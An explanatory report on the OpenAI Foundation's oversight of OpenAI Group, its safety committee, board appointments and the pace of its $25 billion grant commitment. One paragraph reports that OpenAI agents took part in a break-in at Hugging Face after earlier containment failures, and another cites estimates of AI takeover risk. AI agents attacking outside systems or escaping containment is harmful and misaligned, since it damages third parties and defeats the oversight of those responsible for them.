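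| Presumed compliant (8) | Directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets in California; the six approvals; SSC approval right; SSC chair's observer role; meetings with officials; 21 days' notice; director training |
| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain (1) | Governance policies and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | The safety rule; resources for the Foundation; independent majority on OpenAI Group's board |
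| To be determined (2) | Second Foundation-only director; first annual report |

The most troubling finding in Not For Private Gain's review is the lack of public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people for its philanthropy. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI may have assigned them staff without announcing it. If it has not, the Foundation's board bears much of the responsibility, because it makes the final decision on what resources the company must provide.

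Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests he doesn't see oversight as the Foundation's main job. He described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That fits poorly with the commitments to the states, which put the SSC inside the Foundation so that people with no duty to shareholders would make the final decisions on safety.

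The review also criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it left out the new corporate structure and the SSC's power to require mitigations. The framework also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, even though OpenAI had judged that its Astra model might have reached that level in cyber operations. OpenAI promised an update in August 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was improvising its safeguards for Astra in the meantime.

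In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. Staff had seen signs of earlier containment failures since May, but the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about them. The power to halt a release does little to prevent harm during testing, so the committee would have needed early warning and a say in how OpenAI ran its evaluations. By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents, according to InternetUA's version of a TechCrunch report.

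### Developments since the review

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. If no one else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

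His appointment satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the commitment, which said that at least two Foundation directors would not serve on the company's board. It is less clear whether it satisfies California's wording, which requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, Christiano does not count. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the boards by one person, whereas adding Christiano left it unchanged. But he brings expertise in AI safety that few existing directors could match.

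He is also unusually outspoken for a board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he estimated the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now". OpenAI evidently chose an overseer who is willing to criticize it, but he is one member of a committee whose authority over research, as opposed to releases, is unclear.

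Christiano asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The annual report is the main document OpenAI owes the public for that purpose. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after closing. OpenAI Group had not published it by early September, and whether it has done so since is unconfirmed. Not For Private Gain had asked that the report cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff the SSC had, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack.

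California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. It is unconfirmed whether the complaint also alleges a breach of the memorandum. If it does, a court may have to decide what the safety rule requires of directors in practice, and OpenAI may have to produce the SSC's contract and records. If it does not, the state can still bring that claim later.

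A stock market listing would also test the Foundation's control. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself affect the Class N stock, and OpenAI Group could not weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval and notice to California. But the draft registration is confidential, and it is unconfirmed whether the listing plans fully preserve those rights and the SSC's contract.

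Even if they do, a listing would dilute the Foundation further and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, for example, removal would take the holders of about 78% of the other shares, down from about 85% today. A listing would also give the Foundation's directors a daily share price to consider. Not For Private Gain has already raised the concern that the warrant, whose payout depends on that price, could bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly.

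## The $25 billion commitment and the Foundation's spending so far

On the day the recapitalization closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion to two causes: health and curing diseases, and technical solutions to AI resilience. This was about 19% of the Foundation's $130 billion stake. Taylor listed open health datasets and funding for scientists as first steps, but he gave no deadline for spending the money and did not say how it would be split between the two causes.

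The Foundation does not appear to have set either since. When it made its first grants that December, it had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline in January 2026, and in June the Foundation still expected to invest the $25 billion "in the years ahead". The pledge is also voluntary. It is not among the 20 commitments to the attorneys general that Not For Private Gain reviewed, so the states have no specific promise to enforce if the Foundation gives the money slowly.

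### What OpenAI means by AI resilience

Taylor compared resilience to cybersecurity. The internet needed an ecosystem of protection for power grids, hospitals, banks and individuals, and he argued that AI needs a similar one. On this view, besides making each model safe, society needs defenses that work when a model fails or someone misuses it.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience program, used electricity as an example in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Early wiring started fires and electrocuted people, until insulation, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing bodies made it safe. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought AI's benefits depended primarily on alignment, the technical problem of making models act as people intend. He now considers alignment only one part of the work. His program starts with four areas:

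- **Biology:** making it harder to create dangerous pathogens, detecting outbreaks early, and developing defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organizations that cannot afford strong defenses of their own
- **Model safety:** independent testing of AI models and research on alignment
- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development

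### How shares become grants

Because almost all its wealth is OpenAI Group stock, the Foundation has three main ways to fund grants:

1. It can sell shares to investors. At the early 2026 valuation of $852 billion, raising $1 billion means selling about 0.12% of the company, and raising the full $25 billion means selling about 2.9%.
2. It can transfer shares to a grantee, which then has to find a buyer. Private companies usually restrict who may own their shares, so this might require OpenAI Group's consent.
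3. It can borrow against the shares. It then keeps any future growth but has to pay interest, and a fall in the share price could force it to sell at a bad time.

The Foundation does not appear to have published its current cash balance, its share sales or any restrictions on selling. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that the Foundation might make a multibillion-dollar share sale, but whether it did is unconfirmed. The Foundation must have raised cash, because it has paid out several hundred million dollars, far more than it had on hand at the start of 2025. The money could have come from share sales, loans or OpenAI Group itself. If it came from OpenAI Group, the Foundation would depend on the company it supervises for its grant budget.

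Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, the Chronicle reported. Holding the shares has been profitable so far, and by February 2026 the stake had gained about twice the amount of the whole commitment. But a charity with nearly all its money in one company could lose much of its budget in a crash. A stock market listing would make selling easier, although large shareholders usually agree not to sell for the first few months.

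The Foundation may also give grantees computing power instead of cash. It advertised in *Open roles* for someone to secure "tokens and model access" from OpenAI Group and to explore buying or renting computing capacity elsewhere.

### Spending from 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Chronicle. In July 2025, on the advice of a temporary commission of nonprofit leaders, it promised $50 million to community organizations through what became the People-First AI Fund. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, and in December 208 of them received a total of $40.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These awards account for almost all of the roughly $41 million the Foundation granted in 2025, a total reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI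 Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The Foundation gave out the remaining $9.5 million in 2026, mostly to health organizations. One recipient, Every Cure, uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases to find new uses for the drugs.

The Foundation announced a much larger budget in March 2026. It expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Jobs and community programs fall outside the two causes announced in October 2025, so only part of the $1 billion counts toward the $25 billion. The main announcements since then are:

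- **Alzheimer's disease, April:** more than $100 million for six research institutions, as Trefethen explained in *AI for Alzheimer's*.
- **Jobs and the economy, May:** an initial $250 million for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work, which Siddarth and Zaremba (2026) announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*.
- **AI resilience, June:** more than $130 million in grants that Zaremba said the Foundation was finalizing.
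- **Health data, September:** more than $125 million, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) in *Public Data for Health*.
- **Community groups, October:** a second $50 million People-First round for 163 nonprofits, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
- **City services, October:** a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI. It is unconfirmed how much of this the OpenAI Foundation is paying.
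- **Hepatitis C, also in 2026:** a $100 million initiative with the Common Health Coalition, a group founded by insurers, hospitals and doctors, according to Granted AI's *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem*.

These items add up to roughly $800 million. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. It therefore approved its planned amount for the year about four months early, though most of the money may not have reached grantees yet. Funders often pay research grants over several years, so a gap between approvals and payments is normal.

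### What the grants pay for

The largest grant with a published recipient and amount appears to be $40 million for the UNC Lineberger Comprehensive Cancer Center in North Carolina, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). The money supports work on personalized cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to recognize proteins on the surface of their tumor.

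Designers now choose these proteins largely by sequencing a tumor cell and predicting which targets will appear on its surface, because measuring the targets directly is difficult and expensive. UNC will measure them directly across hundreds of tumors, test how strongly patients' immune systems react to each one, and publish the data without patients' identities, which researchers can then use to train AI models. UNC will also compare several vaccine formulations in clinical trials for triple-negative breast cancer.

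CTD Commons, another recipient from the health data program, will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them. These files contain material that rarely appears in journals, such as animal studies, manufacturing details and letters from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Alzheimer's program also plans to test treatments that companies have little reason to put through expensive trials, such as lithium orotate and an off-patent shingles vaccine. Both projects suit a charity because the results would be useful to many people but hard to sell.

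Spending on AI resilience is harder to assess because the recipients of the $130 million don't appear to have been publicly listed by early December, although Zaremba promised in June to name them soon. The closest example with a named recipient is RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation became a founding partner in June, but the size of its contribution is unconfirmed. Zaremba considers economic effects part of the broader resilience agenda, although the Foundation runs a separate program for them.

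The missing names matter more for resilience than for health because some of the resilience money should go to people who test AI models independently, possibly including OpenAI's own. The public can't judge these testers' independence without knowing who they are and what conditions they accepted.

### Who runs the philanthropy

Jacob Trefethen leads life sciences. He previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The newsletter Sources reported that Zaremba left research at OpenAI in March 2026 to lead AI resilience. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads the program that helps charities and other civil society groups use AI. Robert Kaiden is chief financial officer, and Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, runs operations.

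The board was searching for an executive director in March. The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September, and its list of recent announcements in early November included no appointment. Of its three program leaders, all but Trefethen came from OpenAI. Their background gives them technical knowledge and contacts but also makes the Foundation look less separate from the company.

### The 5% rule and the dispute over pace

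The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. Five percent of the $167 billion it reported for the end of 2025 would be about $8.4 billion a year, or about $7 billion without the warrant, which it can't spend.

| Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|
| 2025 grants, about $41 million | 0.02% |
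| March 2026 plan, at least $1 billion in a year | 0.6% |
| Grants approved at the recent pace, about $1.5 billion a year | 0.9% |
| A 5% payout, about $8.4 billion a year | 5% |

Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and Not For Private Gain argues that if he is even roughly right, money for preparing society is most useful now. At $1.5 billion a year, the Foundation would take about 17 years to spend $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward the commitment.

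OpenAI did not respond when the Chronicle asked how much it expected to give each year relative to its assets. One defense is that a new grantmaker needs time. Major foundations often spend six to 12 months building their staff and procedures before they open applications, according to Granted AI. This is a good explanation for 2025, when the Foundation had barely two months left after closing, and it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, but the explanation gets weaker with each month. Trefethen's team also needs to find good projects, and rushing to spend $8 billion could waste much of it.

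Illiquidity is a weaker excuse, because the Foundation could probably have raised more cash if its board and OpenAI Group had wanted it to. It can't sell stock in a private company whenever it likes, but a sale of $8.4 billion would have been only about 7% of what investors committed in the early 2026 round. The shares may keep rising, which is a stronger reason to wait, but waiting fits poorly with Taylor's emphasis on having resources before AGI arrives.

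### Whose interests the grants serve

Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity said the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" no matter how much it spends. Critics worry that it will pay for things that help OpenAI's reputation or that OpenAI Group would otherwise fund itself. Not For Private Gain cites RAISE US as its main example, because Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity.

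OpenAI also funds similar work directly. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It also gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative a grant for an international system to flag biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research*. Both reports attribute the money to OpenAI rather than the Foundation. The company's giving for resilience work therefore overlaps with the Foundation's, and no published rule determines which of them pays.

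The Foundation's best reply is that its People-First grants are unrestricted and let recipients choose any AI product or none. PICO California, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, received $450,000 without unusual limits on its advocacy and planned to keep pressing the Foundation to give more, which is good evidence against the charge that the grants buy silence. However, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics during the Musk lawsuit, which could discourage others from speaking out. Grants that teach charities to use AI also enlarge the market for OpenAI's products, even when the grants don't favor those products.

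A much larger sum may depend on a proposal OpenAI made to the Trump administration, under which several AI companies would each give the government 5% of their equity. OpenAI has not said whether its share would come from new stock or from existing holders such as the Foundation. At the $852 billion valuation, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, dilution would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $9 billion. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5% from its own stake, it would give up the full $43 billion, which is more than its $25 billion commitment.
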